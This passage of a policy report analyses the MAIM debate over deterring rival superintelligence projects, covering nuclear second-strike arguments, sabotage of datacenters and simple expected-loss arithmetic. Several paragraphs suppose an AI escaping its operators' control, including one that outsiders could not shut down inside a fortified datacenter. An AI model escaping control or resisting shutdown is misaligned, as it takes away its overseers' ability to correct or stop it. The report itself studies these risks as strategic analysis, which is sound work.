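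Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM mainly with an unmanaged race. MAIM looks better than that, but it is less clear whether it is better than a managed race without threats. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects while they watch each other closely and try to keep up. They would also disperse and harden their datacenters so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient. Both proposals came after the reply, so Hendrycks and Khoja could not have addressed them.

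### The nuclear question the reply leaves open

Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the world. The leader's advantage might stay small, a rival might steal the leader's AI, and nuclear powers could probably protect their weapons well enough to keep a credible second strike. Hendrycks and Khoja answer only the first, saying that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. This is a reasonable warning, though a year later Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to do this.

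The Superintelligence Strategy authors say little about nuclear deterrence itself. They write that a state with sole possession of superintelligence "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether", and that the speed at which superintelligence could develop new weapons matters more than any particular weapon. They don't discuss how it would find hidden submarines, how it would cope with the number of warheads, or why a leader would trust a strike that nobody could rehearse. The phrase "secure second-strike" appears once, in a list of MAD's assumptions that they think critics wrongly apply to MAIM.

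Winter-Levy and Lalwani named Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in their nuclear critique in August 2025, several weeks before the reply. Hendrycks and Khoja respond by name to all the critics of MAIM discussed above, but not to these two. They may not have seen the critique, or may have already written most of their article. But Wildeford and Delaney had also raised the second-strike objection, in an essay that the reply discusses repeatedly, so Hendrycks's claim about nuclear deterrence counts as "restated".

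Hendrycks and Khoja also use stronger wording about dominance in their reply. *Superintelligence Strategy* said a strategic monopoly "could" establish one state's complete control, while Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state with sole access to superintelligence "would likely" have the power to dominate its rivals completely. They no longer mention subnuclear dominance, so it is unclear whether "completely" means that the rivals' nuclear weapons would stop protecting them.

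The April 2025 revision of *Superintelligence Strategy* left the March passage on superweapons unchanged but softened the claim about sabotage. An earlier text of the executive summary said states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The April version says they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". It names no critic there, so the change on sabotage counts as "narrowed".

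Schmidt and Wang did not sign the September reply, so this report does not classify their responses. It classifies Hendrycks's position only up to that article. His journal later published Pimpale's case for a disarming strike, but editors often publish arguments they don't fully accept, so this doesn't establish that Hendrycks agrees with it.

### Sabotage if the warheads still work

If second strikes are secure, the case for sabotage depends mainly on loss of control. In the earlier example of Small and Large's datacenters, Small's expected loss was 3 from waiting, if its warheads still worked, and 5 from sabotage. Suppose there is also a 0.2% chance that Large will lose control of its AI, and that Small counts the resulting catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. This adds 2 to the expected loss from waiting, so the two options are equally bad. If the chance is any higher, Small should choose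 sabotage, provided that sabotage would prevent the catastrophe.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a full-throttle recursion to end in loss of control, so they could concede everything the nuclear critics say about submarines and still have a strong case for stopping one. But that would be a different strategy, because fear of an uncontrolled AI and fear of being disarmed require different reassurance. Large can reduce Small's fear of an uncontrolled AI by slowing down, adding safeguards and admitting inspectors. Those measures would not reassure Small if it feared being disarmed, because the most dangerous AI would then be one that obeyed Large perfectly.

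Secure warheads would also weaken the case for sabotaging projects whose AI is unlikely to escape control. Small might still lose influence if Large built a well-supervised superintelligence, but it would have much less reason to risk a war. Large would also suffer if its AI escaped, so Small might be able to persuade it to slow down. But if Large's leaders thought their safeguards were adequate, they would probably see sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

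The same question affects the dispute over hardening datacenters. Mazarr wants to protect them, while Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave them vulnerable. Small can tolerate a fortified datacenter more easily if nothing developed there can disarm it. Mazarr partly recognises this link. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with years of testing and manufacturing before much of it becomes useful, so he sees less danger from weapons that could disarm a country. His argument doesn't remove the danger that outsiders would be unable to shut down an AI in a fortified datacenter if it escaped its operators' control.

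### When sabotage could turn nuclear

Wildeford and Delaney worry that sabotage could itself lead to nuclear war. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Washington could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, hiding its progress and fortifying its datacenters, though Wildeford and Delaney call this approach risky.

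Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American threat, which supposedly protects the American grid, to show that vague red lines can deter. But the escalation ladder in "Superintelligence Strategy" includes cyberattacks on the power plants that supply datacenters. Those plants are critical infrastructure, so the same threat could apply to MAIM.

A missile attack would be more dangerous because radar can't show whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead. Hendrycks and colleagues want datacenters built far from cities to protect civilians, and they note that the superpowers put missile silos far from cities for the same reason. If a datacenter were near a silo, a conventional strike on the datacenter could look like the start of a counterforce strike. A country that launches on warning might have only minutes to decide whether its silos were under attack.

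Sabotage need not lead to nuclear war. Large would have good reason not to start one over a spoiled training run, especially if Small could retaliate. Large might not even know that sabotage had caused the failure. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks partly because some leave few obvious signs. They also say that MAIM adds to MAD and doesn't replace it. Sabotage is therefore safest for Small while its nuclear deterrent still works, which is also when it has the least reason to fear domination.

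The danger is greater if a state has many nuclear weapons but no good way to interfere with its rival's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' AI projects or stealing their best models. They hope that agreed limits and inspections would prevent this, but Russia would have little to offer in return if its own AI programme remained weak.

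In the example, suppose that nuclear war and loss of control would each be a loss of 1,000 for Small. If sabotage would prevent a 10% chance of losing control but create a 5% chance of nuclear war, it still has the lower expected loss, at 55 against 103 for waiting. If it would prevent only a 0.5% chance of losing control and create a 1% chance of nuclear war, waiting is better, with an expected loss of 8 against 15 for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja don't estimate either probability.
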